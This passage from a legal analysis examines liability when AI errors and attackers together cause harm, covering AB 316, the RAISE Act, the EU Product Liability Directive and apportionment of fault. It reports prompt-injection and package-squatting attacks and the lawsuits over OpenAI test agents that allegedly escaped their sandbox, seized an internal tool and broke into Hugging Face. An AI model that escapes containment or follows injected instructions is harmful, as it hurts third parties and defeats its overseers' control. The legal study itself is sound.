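The programmer acts after the attacker and could have checked the package, but this is unlikely to free the developer or the tool maker from liability. Under section 447 of the Second Restatement, another person's carelessness is not a superseding cause if the defendant should have expected it, and people ask coding assistants for help partly because they don't know which packages to use. The programmer's carelessness would more likely reduce the damages.

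A tool maker that lets an agent install packages without asking anyone is closest to the decorator, because it controls access and leaves it unsecured. Registries such as npm have a better defence under *Smith v Littlewoods*, at least for invented package names that nobody has reported to them. Once a researcher sends a registry a list of these names, the registry knows about the danger on its own property, and Lord Goff's last exception starts to apply.

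A developer would be harder to hold liable for PromptMink, in which the attackers themselves created the model's tendency to recommend their packages. The developer would be liable only if a court thought the developer should have expected this kind of manipulation and had a reasonable way to resist it.

The malware might also harm customers of the programmer's company by stealing their data. These customers have no dealings with the model's developer, and a court could limit the duty to a smaller group, as Lord Diplock did in the yacht owners' case. Otherwise, one wrong package name could make the developer liable to people separated from it by several contracts.

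### California's AB 316

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, usually called AB 316, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff, and it bars the defence "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

The statute still lets a defendant present "any other affirmative defense, including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and "other evidence relevant to the comparative fault of any other person or entity".

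The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), as introduced in January, contained the prohibition without these exceptions and covered only those who developed or used the AI. The state senate amended the bill on 2 September to clarify its effect on other defences and evidence, according to the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025), a later analysis of the bill. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* lists the technology association TechNet and the state Chamber of Commerce among the opponents, and a federation of labour unions among the supporters.

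The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", which seems right. A company can no longer defend itself by blaming its software as an independent actor, but the victim still has to prove every element of the claim. When an AI error and an attacker together cause harm, the company can also still argue that the attacker's conduct was a superseding cause, because that defence concerns causation and foreseeability.

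AB 316 would make almost no difference to the Instagram case. Meta blamed other code and the attackers, not an assistant acting on its own, and a court could consider both arguments under the law's exceptions.

### The clause in New York's RAISE Act

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, directly addressed human attackers. The version the legislature passed that year applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train the most advanced AI models. It concerned "critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, that such a model had caused or materially enabled in specified ways.

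The definition ended with a rule on causation. A harm "inflicted by an intervening human actor" would not count as a result of the developer's activities unless three conditions were met:

- the developer's activities were "a substantial factor in bringing about the harm";
- the person's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of the developer's activities";
- the conduct "could have been reasonably prevented or mitigated" through "alternative design, or security measures, or safety protocols".

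The word "probable" brings this closer to Lord Reid's approach in *Dorset Yacht* and makes it more favourable to developers than section 449, under which a crime need not be probable if it is the hazard the defendant should have guarded against. A developer whose model helped one terrorist among millions of users could argue that the attack was foreseeable but not probable. The third condition would usually favour the victim, because after an attack it is easy to think of a security measure that might have stopped it.

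The clause would not have covered the Instagram hijackings, which fell far below the threshold for critical harm. If a court had applied the same three conditions to them, Meta would probably not have escaped liability. The missing check was a substantial factor in the hijackings, they were a probable consequence of letting strangers request reset links, and a working check would have prevented them.

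The act also did not let victims sue. Only the attorney general could enforce it, and a developer could argue that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025, subject to an amending bill. *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, an encyclopedia entry on the law, lists that bill as A9449. The clause on intervening human actors is probably no longer in the act, because Hochul had agreed with legislators to bring it closer to SB 53, California's law on advanced AI models, which defines catastrophic risk without an equivalent test. The 2025 wording is therefore better evidence of how legislators thought about the problem than of the law a New York court would apply today.

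### The lawsuits over OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No outside attacker had directed them, so the resulting lawsuits raise the question of whether a company is responsible when there is no criminal third party to blame.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit group, was the first to sue OpenAI, on 29 September in San Francisco Superior Court. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) sets out the group's allegations. OpenAI was testing AI agents' hacking abilities without the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. The agents were supposed to have no internet access, but by 26 May they had found a way out through an internal software tool, and on 26 June they took administrator control of it. OpenAI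 took the tool offline on 5 July and resumed testing two days later. On 10 and 11 July, about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, using leaked credentials and a malicious dataset to obtain confidential information.

LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer-crime law, which prohibits knowingly accessing a computer system without permission. It sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, on the ground that its staff had to drop other work to respond to the incident. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that the group wants an order against further unauthorised access, not damages. OpenAI called the incident serious but the lawsuit "completely without merit".

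LASST relies on AB 316 to stop OpenAI from saying that the agents acted alone. Removing that defence may not be enough, because LASST still has to prove that OpenAI acted "knowingly". *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports the group's allegation that employees or officers caused the access with actual knowledge or "in willful blindness". The decision to resume testing on 7 July is the group's most useful fact, but OpenAI might have known that agents had taken over an internal tool without knowing that they would attack another company.

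California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a separate lawsuit on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, a danger or interference affecting the community at large. It alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and that it has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI maintains that it learned of the loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that Bonta also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Agent Cybersecurity Incidents* (2026) notes that OpenAI pointed to stronger safeguards and the reports it had published.

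Bonta's complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. A negligence claimant would make the same argument about a human criminal. OpenAI may still contest foreseeability under AB 316, and it could try to put some of the fault on whoever leaked the credentials. But it cannot argue that the agents were independent wrongdoers whose decision ended its responsibility. If an outsider had hijacked the same agents and used them to attack Hugging Face, OpenAI could have raised a superseding-cause defence, although the purpose of a sealed testing environment would have counted against it.

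Neither lawsuit is a negligence claim for damages, so a victory for LASST or the state would not establish what a careless developer owes a victim. No ruling on the merits of either case had emerged by early December 2026. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Donald Hawthorne, a lawyer at Carter Ledyard, asks whether negligence is a suitable framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that AI agents will harm outsiders.

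## Telling a defective product from a misused one

Unlike a negligence claim, a product liability claim does not depend on how careful the company was. The court judges the product, and the maker may have to pay for a defect even if careful testing would have missed it. California's Supreme Court adopted this rule, called strict liability, in 1963, after a home power tool threw a piece of wood at a man's head. The victim still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused a kind of damage the law compensates.

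When an AI error and an attacker together cause harm, a company gains little by showing that it took care. Its natural defense is that the product was sound and somebody misused it.

### What counts as a defect

A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its design, like one cracked bottle in a batch. It has a design defect when the design itself is unsafe, even if every unit was built as planned. Inadequate warnings can also make a product defective.

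Software bugs don't fit this scheme well. Meta's faulty email check resembles a manufacturing defect because the product departed from its design, but it also resembles a design defect because it affected everyone who used the system. A victim would prefer to call it a manufacturing defect, because then the maker's care is irrelevant. For design defects, courts reintroduce some of the questions about reasonableness that strict liability was supposed to avoid.

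American courts have two main tests for a design defect. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. California limits this test to products that jurors can judge from everyday experience. Jurors don't need an expert to tell them that account holders expect password reset links not to go to strangers. It is harder to say what an ordinary person expects an AI assistant to do when it reads a hostile email.

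Under the risk-benefit test, a court compares the design with a safer one and weighs the harm the safer design would avoid against its added cost and any loss of usefulness. The American Law Institute's 1998 Restatement on product liability requires the victim to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. California instead makes the manufacturer justify its design once the victim has shown that the design caused the injury.

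Suppose a strict email check would prevent 20,000 hijackings a year, each costing the victim $100, for a total saving of $2 million. The check would also lock out owners who have lost access to their old address, at a cost of $100 each. If it locks out 10,000 owners, it costs them $1 million and is still worth having. If it locks out 30,000, it costs them $3 million and does more harm than good. A claimant would then propose another design, such as sending those owners to a human agent.

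### Misuse that a maker should expect

Makers cannot limit their liability to the uses they had in mind. A federal appeals court held in 1968 that General Motors had to design for collisions because they were plainly going to happen, even though cars are not meant to be crashed. A furniture maker should likewise expect people to stand on chairs. Misuse helps the maker only if it was so unusual, or so costly to guard against, that a reasonable design would not have allowed for it.

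Criminal use is harder to classify because a criminal can either use a product's ordinary function, as a poisoner uses a kitchen blender, or exploit a failure in it, as a burglar does with a lock that any key opens. Both uses are foreseeable, but only the lock is less safe than it should be, so foreseeability alone doesn't distinguish a defective product from a misused one. A safer lock would still work for its owner, whereas a blender that poisoners couldn't use would be useless to cooks too.

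### Guns that work as designed

In American law, guns are the main example of a product that works properly and is used for crime. The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, passed in 2005, bars most lawsuits against gun makers and dealers over other people's criminal use of their products. One exception covers companies that knowingly break a law on the sale or marketing of guns.

Mexico relied on that exception when it sued seven American gun manufacturers, alleging that they had aided and abetted illegal sales to traffickers who supplied drug cartels. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in June 2025. The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) reproduces much of Justice Elena Kagan's opinion. She accepted that some dealers sold to traffickers and that the manufacturers knew it. But she wrote that an ordinary merchant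 who knows some customers will misuse the goods is not an accomplice unless the merchant also does something to promote the crime.

Kagan contrasted Mexico's claim with a 1943 case in which a mail-order pharmacy sold a small-town doctor at least 300 times as much morphine as an average doctor needed. The pharmacy gave him special discounts and used high-pressure sales methods, even though the authorities had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a supplier. By Mexico's own account, the gun makers treated rogue dealers like any other dealer.

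Mexico also objected to the guns' design, arguing that the companies could have made serial numbers that criminals could not remove. Kagan replied that federal law did not require such numbers and that omitting them did not show the makers had joined in the crimes. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson objected in a separate opinion that Mexico was attacking "practices that legislatures and voters have declined to prohibit" (quoted in Howe, 2025, *Justices reject Mexico's suit against gun manufacturers*).

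The law firm Weil (2025) considers the ruling important for any company that faces liability because some customers misuse its products. An AI developer could cite it if a victim accused the developer of helping a fraudster. It would help much less against a claim that the product was defective, because a maker can be liable for a defect it never knew about, whereas an accomplice must want the crime to succeed. The Court did not consider whether the gun makers had been negligent, because the 2005 act rules out claims based on negligence alone.

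The act has an exception for defective guns, but if somebody deliberately fires the gun and thereby commits a crime, the law treats the shooting as "the sole proximate cause" of the injury. The maker is then not liable, even if a defect in the gun contributed to the harm. No such general rule protects software companies, and Congress would have had little need to write one for guns if the ordinary law of defects already had the same effect.

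### The European directive

Article 13 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, does not reduce a maker's liability when a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage. The maker's liability may be reduced or removed when the victim's own fault contributed.

The recitals, which explain the purpose of the articles, apply this to hackers. Recital 55 of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), in the text that went forward for signature, gives the example of "a third party exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability of a product". If the vulnerability makes the product less safe than the public is entitled to expect, the maker owes the victim full compensation but can still try to recover money from the attacker under national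 law.

The 1985 directive had an almost identical rule on third parties, but lawyers disagreed about whether that directive covered software. The new directive explicitly covers software, whether people install it on a device or use it through the cloud. The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. So does a company that sells someone else's system under its own name, or that substantially modifies a system outside the original maker's control. A product can be free, as Meta's assistant was, and still be covered if the company supplies it commercially.

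A court decides whether a product is defective by considering the safety that the public is entitled to expect, including "safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements". It also considers foreseeable use, which includes use by a machine operator who loses concentration or a child who doesn't follow instructions. However, when recital 46 explains when courts should presume a defect, it limits foreseeable use to lawful behaviour, so an account hijacker's request would probably not qualify as foreseeable use. A victim could still argue that people are entitled to expect a product to resist such requests, just as a lock that is too easy to break can be defective even though burglary is not one of its uses.

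The maker's responsibility also continues after the sale. Normally, a maker can escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. That defence is unavailable if the defect came from software under the maker's control, including an update, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. A maker that can still send updates has control, and AI companies that run their models on their own servers would find it hard to deny that they do.

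If a company buys a model and builds it into an assistant, the victim can claim against the assistant's maker for a defect in either part. The model's developer is also liable if the model was a defective component, but not if the fault lay in the design of the larger product. The developer could therefore defend itself by proving that the assistant's maker had given an adequate model unsafe permissions. The victim would not have to wait for the two companies to settle that dispute before claiming.

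Victims also get help with evidence. Once a victim has made a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant documents, and if the company doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court must also presume a defect or causation if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or the causal link is likely. The company may rebut these presumptions. In a case like the Instagram hijackings, disclosure would let a victim examine the supposedly separate code path instead of relying on the company's letter.

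### Where the directive stops

This help applies only to damage the directive covers, and companies cannot claim as victims. The directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property, except property used only for work. It also covers the destruction or corruption of data, unless the owner used the data even partly for professional purposes.

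Invasion of privacy and purely financial loss do not create a claim by themselves, which would exclude much of the harm in the Instagram hijackings. If an intruder read somebody's messages, the victim would have to use data protection law instead. If the intruder deleted family photographs, the victim could claim the cost of recovering them, but would have no material loss if Meta restored them for free. A shopkeeper whose business account disappeared would have no claim for the data. Article 13 removes the argument about the attacker, but many victims of account theft would have no claim in which to use it.

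The victim's own fault could also matter. The recital gives the example of someone who negligently fails to install a security update. A company might argue that an account holder who left two-factor authentication off was similarly at fault. That argument seems weaker, because two-factor authentication was optional and the user had no reason to think the ordinary reset process was broken.

The directive would not apply to the 2026 hijackings. It covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026 (a correction published in May changed the date from 9 December), and Meta launched its assistant in March. But a product that is substantially modified by an update counts as newly supplied, so an old launch date does not exempt it permanently.

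National parliaments also have to turn the directive into law, and many are late. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith's survey *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve countries had drafts, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known public progress. Germany has since finished too. Its parliament passed the law on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Austria had still not put a government bill before parliament on 4 December.

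These delays matter because the directive does not apply directly within member states. National laws will also differ. The guide *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) reports that Finland's draft omits a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. Germany and most of the other countries examined keep it.

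### Chatbots in American courts

US law is less settled on whether a chatbot is a product. Product liability developed around physical goods, and courts have been unwilling to apply it to ideas. In 1991, a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim by two people who had eaten poisonous mushrooms after relying on a published guide. But the court suggested that software might be treated differently if it failed to do what its maker designed it to do.

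The leading chatbot ruling came in May 2025, in a case against Character Technologies, whose app lets people talk to invented characters. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son killed himself following long conversations with one of them. Judge Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, allowed most of the claims to continue. She treated the app as a product only where the claims arose from its defects rather than from the ideas or expressions in it. She also allowed a claim against Google as the maker of a component. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury or appeals court tested her reasoning.

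Her distinction should help people harmed by an agent's actions, because an assistant that sends a reset link to a stranger has done more than express an idea. A model that names a nonexistent package in a chat has only supplied information. EU law draws a similar line. In 2021, the EU's highest court held that a newspaper's mistaken advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive likewise excludes information, though it covers software that causes damage "through its execution".

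No attacker was involved in Garcia's case, or in the lawsuit that the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, brought against OpenAI in California. But any company facing a claim over an attack could use the defence OpenAI raised in the Raine case. In November 2025 OpenAI argued that Raine's misuse of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm. It cited terms that barred minors from using the service without a parent's consent and barred everyone from bypassing its safety measures, and a clause under which people used the service at their own risk.

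A use that breaks the terms is unauthorised, but the company may still have been able to foresee it. A rule against bypassing safety measures even suggests that the company knew people would try. The terms are more useful as evidence of a user's own fault, but less so after an attack, because the person who broke them is usually not the person bringing the claim. The mother in the voice-cloning scam, for example, may never have used the tool or agreed to its terms. In the EU, a contract cannot exclude or limit the maker's liability to an injured person under the directive, and warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

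### When a manipulated model "worked as intended"

Meta wrote that its assistant "functioned as intended". That is a good answer to a claim that the product departed from its design, at least if the assistant and the recovery code count as separate products. But it doesn't address a claim that the design was unsafe, because that claim is about what the company intended. In Europe, treating the assistant and the code as separate products wouldn't help Meta much, since a manufacturer is liable for a defective component it builds into its own product.

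Developers can similarly argue that a model hit by prompt injection, such as one that follows instructions in an email, is following text as it was trained to do. Some companies therefore classify such attacks as a limitation of AI rather than a vulnerability. Several companies that received the HalluSquatting report gave similar answers. In 2025, Google declined to treat a method of hiding instructions to its Gemini model in invisible characters as a security bug, and described the danger as social engineering.

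Microsoft gave EchoLeak, the email attack on Copilot, an official vulnerability number and fixed the flaw behind it. But in January 2026 it was reported to have rejected several other Copilot findings from the engineer John Russell, including prompt injections that revealed the assistant's standing instructions. It said they did not cross a security boundary, meaning that an attacker gained no access to anything protected.

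Such decisions do not settle whether a product is defective. A court would ask how safe the whole product was, and an assistant that strangers can use to harm its user may be less safe than people expect even if no single line of code is wrong. A vulnerability number does not prove a legal defect either, since the public cannot reasonably expect software to have no vulnerabilities.

The companies' best argument is that nobody knows how to make a language model immune to prompt injection. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that such attacks might never be fully preventable. But the European defence for undiscoverable defects does not cover a known problem just because nobody can fix it, and prompt injection has been public knowledge since 2022. Under the American risk-benefit test, a maker can still be liable for an unfixable weakness in the model if it could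 have built a safer system around the model.

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published CaMeL, a design that separates a user's instructions from the material an agent reads and limits what that material can affect. In their tests, it completed 77% of tasks with guaranteed protection against the attacks it was built to stop, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. A maker that left out such protection could argue that its customers need the extra seven percentage points. That argument is stronger for an agent that summarises news than for one that can send money.

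### One test for three cases

Most of what these rules have in common can be captured by comparing the product with a reasonably safe version that still does its job for ordinary users at an acceptable cost. If the safer version would have prevented the harm even though the attacker acted the same way, the product was defective. If it would have served the attacker just as well, the attacker misused a sound product. This comparison is only a guide, because courts disagree about who must prove what, and a defect does not guarantee compensation.

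A version of Meta's support assistant with a working email check would have refused the hijackers' requests, and Meta could hardly call the check impractical when it had meant to include one. The assistant was defective in the ordinary sense of the word, and the hijackers' crime doesn't change this. Meta's strongest defence would concern the type of damage, because product liability law in the United States, like the European directive, generally does not compensate purely financial loss.

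**The invented package.** Whether the system is defective depends on what it does. A coding agent that installs packages by itself could hold back very new ones, though this would delay programmers somewhat, so an agent without such a precaution is probably defective. A chatbot that only suggests a name is a harder case. A registry check would not catch a name that an attacker had already registered, and the developer could argue that the chatbot's answer was information, not a product. In Europe, a programmer could claim for personal files that the malware destroyed on a home computer, but not for files used for work.

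In the voice-cloning scam, the tool copied the son's voice accurately. Honest customers want that too, so making the tool less accurate would not improve it. This looks like the gun cases, but a maker can also control whose voice a customer may copy. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, examined six voice-cloning products in 2025 and found that four had no meaningful technical barrier to copying someone's voice without consent. The other two had made it harder, for example by requiring a recording of the speaker reading a consent statement.

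A claimant could present that requirement as a reasonable alternative design. The tool would then be defective even though it made no error, so product liability would cover a case that is not a compound incident. The maker would reply that the fraudster could have used a less restrictive tool, and that actors and people losing their voices need easy cloning. The second point is weak for actors if they can simply read the statement aloud, but someone who has already lost their voice cannot. Even if the mother won that argument, the directive would not compensate her, because she lost only money.

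## Dividing the damages between a careless firm and a deliberate attacker

A victim who wins a claim against a careless company may still not recover the whole loss. In an American negligence case, the jury usually assigns each party a percentage of the fault, and much of it may go to an attacker whom nobody can find. State law then determines whether the company pays the attacker's share or the victim goes without it. Vandall's *A Critique of the Restatement (Third), Apportionment* notes that the subject affects any damages suit with several wrongdoers, including wrongdoers who are bankrupt or have not been sued, though it concedes that the subject looks "arcane and academic" at first.

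### One loss of $100,000

Suppose a company deploys an AI assistant, and an attacker exploits an error in it, costing a victim $100,000. The jury finds the victim 10% at fault, the company 30% and the attacker 60%. The police never identify the attacker, and no party alone caused any part of the loss.

Comparative fault reduces the victim's damages by the victim's percentage of fault, so this victim can recover at most $90,000 in total. Most American states use some version of this rule. A few, including Maryland, keep the older rule of contributory negligence, under which a victim who was even slightly at fault recovers nothing.

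The states also differ on who owes the remaining $90,000. Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own percentage, so the deployer pays $30,000 and the victim would have to get the other $60,000 from the attacker. Under joint and several liability, the victim may collect the full $90,000 from any liable party, which here means the deployer. The deployer may then claim $60,000 from the attacker, but it can't collect while the attacker is unidentified.

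Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), who studied how jurors divide fault when generative AI is involved, describe a compromise between these rules in which a defendant owes the whole amount only if it bears at least 51% of the fault. At 30%, the deployer would again pay $30,000. Another compromise divides the share that nobody can collect among the remaining parties, in proportion to their own fault. The victim and the deployer are at fault in the ratio 1 to 3, so the victim absorbs $15,000 of the attacker's $60,000 and the deployer pays the other $45,000, for a total of $75,000. A California appeal court did this in 1983 when one wrongdoer was insolvent, raising the shares of the other two from 10% and 40% to 20% and 80%.

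| Rule | Deployer pays | Victim is left with a loss of |
|---|---|---|
| Contributory negligence | $0 | $100,000 |
| Comparative fault with several liability | $30,000 | $70,000 |
| Comparative fault with joint and several liability from 51% | $30,000 | $70,000 |
| Comparative fault with the attacker's share reallocated | $75,000 | $25,000 |
| Comparative fault with joint and several liability | $90,000 | $10,000 |

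California now makes liability joint and several for economic losses, such as lost income, but only several for non-economic ones, such as distress. If $40,000 of the victim's loss were economic and $60,000 were distress, the deployer would owe 90% of the first amount ($36,000) and 30% of the second ($18,000), for a total of $54,000.

These sums apply only if the jury may assign a share to someone who is not in court. States disagree about that, especially when nobody can name the person. If the judge leaves the attacker off the verdict form, the jury divides fault between only the victim and the deployer. If their shares stay in the ratio 1 to 3, the victim bears 25% and the deployer 75%, so the deployer pays $75,000 even under several liability.

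Leaving the attacker out when dividing fault can also hurt the victim. Suppose a jury would have assigned 40% of the fault to the victim, 20% to the deployer and 40% to the attacker. Without the attacker, the same ratio between victim and deployer puts two-thirds of the fault on the victim, and in some states a victim who bears half the fault or more recovers nothing.

### Comparing carelessness with intent

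Assigning the attacker 60% is controversial because it puts a deliberate crime and a careless mistake on the same scale. Courts that allow the comparison note that juries already weigh very different kinds of conduct against each other, such as one driver's speeding and another's faulty brakes. They also think it unfair for a company that made one mistake to pay for all the harm a thief caused.

Courts that refuse to divide damages between a careless company and a deliberate attacker regard carelessness and intent as different in kind. They also object that division weakens the company's duty, because the worse the attacker behaves, the smaller the company's share, even though the company was supposed to keep out exactly such people. If a jury put 95% of a $100,000 loss on a vicious attacker and 5% on the company that let the attacker in, several liability would reduce the company's bill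 to $5,000, and a security check that cost more than that would hardly seem worth installing.

The American Law Institute took a position between these two in its Third Restatement on apportionment, adopted in May 1999. A jury may assign percentages of responsibility to both careless and deliberate wrongdoers. Under Section 8, the jury should consider how aware each party was of the risk, whether the party intended the harm, and how strongly the party's conduct was connected to the result.

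Section 14 then protects the victim from much of the effect. A party that is liable for failing to protect someone from "the specific risk of an intentional tort" (a deliberate civil wrong such as assault or fraud) owes the deliberate wrongdoer's share as well as its own. In the $100,000 example, the deployer would owe 30% plus 60%, or $90,000, even in a state that otherwise uses several liability.

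The section does not make a careless party pay another careless party's share. Suppose the jury splits the 30% into 20% for the deployer and 10% for the model's developer. If both had a duty to protect the victim from the attacker, the deployer owes up to $80,000 and the developer up to $70,000, but the victim can't collect more than $90,000 in total. If the developer had no such duty, it owes only $10,000.

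State courts have accepted verdicts that put most of the fault on the attacker and verdicts that put most of it on the careless party. In *Weidenfeller v. Star & Garter* (1991), an attacker assaulted a man in a bar's parking lot, and the jury put 75% of the fault on the attacker, 20% on the bar and 5% on the man himself. The California appeal court held that the bar owed only 20% of the non-economic damages. In *Hutcherson v. City of Phoenix* (1998), an emergency operator gave too low a priority to a woman's call about a threat, and the man she feared then killed her. The jury put 75% of the fault on the city and 25% on the killer, and Arizona's highest court let the division stand.

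Tennessee's highest court refused to compare a careless defendant's fault with a deliberate attacker's in *Turner v. Jordan* (1997), in which a psychiatric patient had attacked a nurse. It held that a psychiatrist who had carelessly failed to protect the nurse could not reduce his share of the damages by blaming the patient, because the attack was the risk he had created. Florida's highest court reached a similar result the same year in *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald*, about a shooting in a store's parking lot. In 2023 Florida's legislature changed the rule for claims against property owners over crimes on their premises, and juries in those cases must now consider the fault of everyone who contributed.

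Under *Blazovic v. Andrich* (1991), New Jersey courts can generally compare a careless party's fault with a deliberate wrongdoer's, except where the careless party's duty was to prevent the specific wrong that occurred. This rule resembles section 14 and is probably the best guide to how a court would treat an AI company in a state that has not settled the matter. Like section 449 of the Second Restatement, it depends on the purpose of the missing precaution, but here that purpose affects how much the company pays rather than whether it is liable at all.

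Meta's email check existed to keep strangers out of other people's accounts, so under section 14 Meta would owe the hijackers' share along with its own. The developer of a coding model that invents a package name could argue more persuasively that malware is a side issue and that it never undertook to protect anyone from criminals. If a court agreed but still found the developer careless, the developer would owe $30,000 in the example rather than $90,000.

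No formula dictates each party's percentage of the damages. The Shapley value would split the loss equally between a company's error and a single attacker, but a jury is free to ignore that. In Europe, under Article 13 of the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer owes the victim the same amount regardless of the attacker's percentage.

### What the victim or the user could have checked

In this example, each percentage point of the victim's own fault costs the victim $1,000 under any of the main rules. Under several liability, the deployer saves the same amount whether it shifts a point of its fault to the victim or to the attacker. Under joint and several liability, it saves money only by shifting fault to the victim, because it has to pay the attacker's share anyway.

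It is hard to blame an account holder for leaving two-factor authentication off, since it was optional. A programmer who installed a package without looking it up is easier to blame, because warnings about invented packages have been public for years.

A German court has considered whether it matters that people can check an AI's answers for themselves. LG München I (2026), one of Munich's two regional courts, ruled on 28 May in a case about Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above search results. A publishing company found that Google's search box suggested adding the German word for "scam" to its name. The summary for that search began by saying that the publisher was indeed known for dubious business practices, and tied it to unrelated companies. None of the web pages Google cited made that connection.

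Google argued that readers could see that the summary came from other people's websites, could follow the links to check it, and knew not to trust AI-generated information blindly. The court replied that the chance to disprove a statement by further research does not normally free the person who made it from liability. It compared the summary to a newspaper headline, which has to be accurate because many people read nothing else. The summary was complete in itself and had no warning that it might be unreliable. The court added that if readers had to check every link, the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it.

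The court treated the summary as Google's own statement because only Google could influence the AI and its algorithms. It therefore refused Google the protection that search engines have when they merely list other people's pages. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability new. According to the law firm SKW Schwarz, a second German decision took a different approach but applied the same principle, that a provider is responsible for an AI output if people would understand it as the provider's own statement.

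The ruling helps victims of compound incidents only indirectly. The case involved no attacker, and the people who could have checked were Google's readers, not the publisher that sued. The court also granted a temporary injunction rather than damages, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach. A German court can grant such an order without finding anyone at fault. A victim who claimed damages could still receive less because of their own carelessness. Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported in June that the company would appeal.

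The reasoning is still relevant to invented packages. A developer that sells a coding assistant as a way to save time can't easily argue that programmers should have checked every name it suggested. A clear warning beside each suggestion would improve the developer's position, since the Munich court noted that Google's summary had none. The warning would have to be specific enough to help programmers identify which packages to look up, and a general notice that AI makes mistakes doesn't do that.

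### Developers, deployers and their contracts

When a developer and a deployer were both careless, the victim's claim determines only what each owes the victim. The two companies often have a contract that divides the cost between them differently. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of Microsoft, which built its Bing chatbot on an OpenAI model. They left such divisions out of their study because two corporations are well placed to negotiate them, either before the harm or in a settlement afterward.

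Suppose the deployer has paid the victim $90,000 and its contract with the developer contains an indemnity, a promise by the developer to cover claims of this kind. The developer must repay the $90,000, even if the jury assigned it no fault. If the contract also caps the developer's payments at one year's fees, or $12,000, the deployer gets back only that amount and bears the other $78,000. The victim is not a party to the contract and can ignore it, though a small deployer may need the indemnity to stay solvent.

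Under Section 24 of the Third Restatement on apportionment, a settlement releases only the parties it covers. A victim who settles with the developer can therefore still sue the deployer, although the settlement will usually reduce that claim.

Negotiation is less realistic for a small business that buys access to a model on the developer's standard terms. Colorado has restricted such contracts for discrimination claims over important decisions, such as those about employment or education, that automated technology has materially influenced. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires courts to divide responsibility in these cases between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. It replaces the state's earlier AI law and applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

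The law creates no new joint and several liability but leaves in place whatever existing law allows. Under it, a developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. If an employer uses a tool sold for scheduling interviews to reject applicants, the developer can argue that the tool was never meant for that, but the employer remains liable for its own conduct.

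Colorado's new AI law voids any contract clause that makes a developer or deployer cover the other's liability for the other's own discriminatory acts or omissions. The law makes an exception for a developer if the deployer used its system in an unintended way and the developer met its duties to supply information. Either company may still buy insurance. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) suggests that these liability rules may lead companies to keep the risk assessments and management programmes that the new law no longer requires. That seems plausible, because a company that can't pass on the cost of its mistakes has more reason to look for them.

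Colorado's rule shows how a legislature could treat the developer and the deployer when an AI error and an attacker together cause harm. The legislature could set each company's share of fault by its conduct, protect the developer from liability for uses it did not offer, and stop the stronger company from shifting its share to the weaker one. The rule itself wouldn't apply to the Instagram hijackings, which had nothing to do with discrimination. It also divides fault only between developers and deployers, and doesn't mention outsiders who manipulate the system.

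### Jurors who blame the AI

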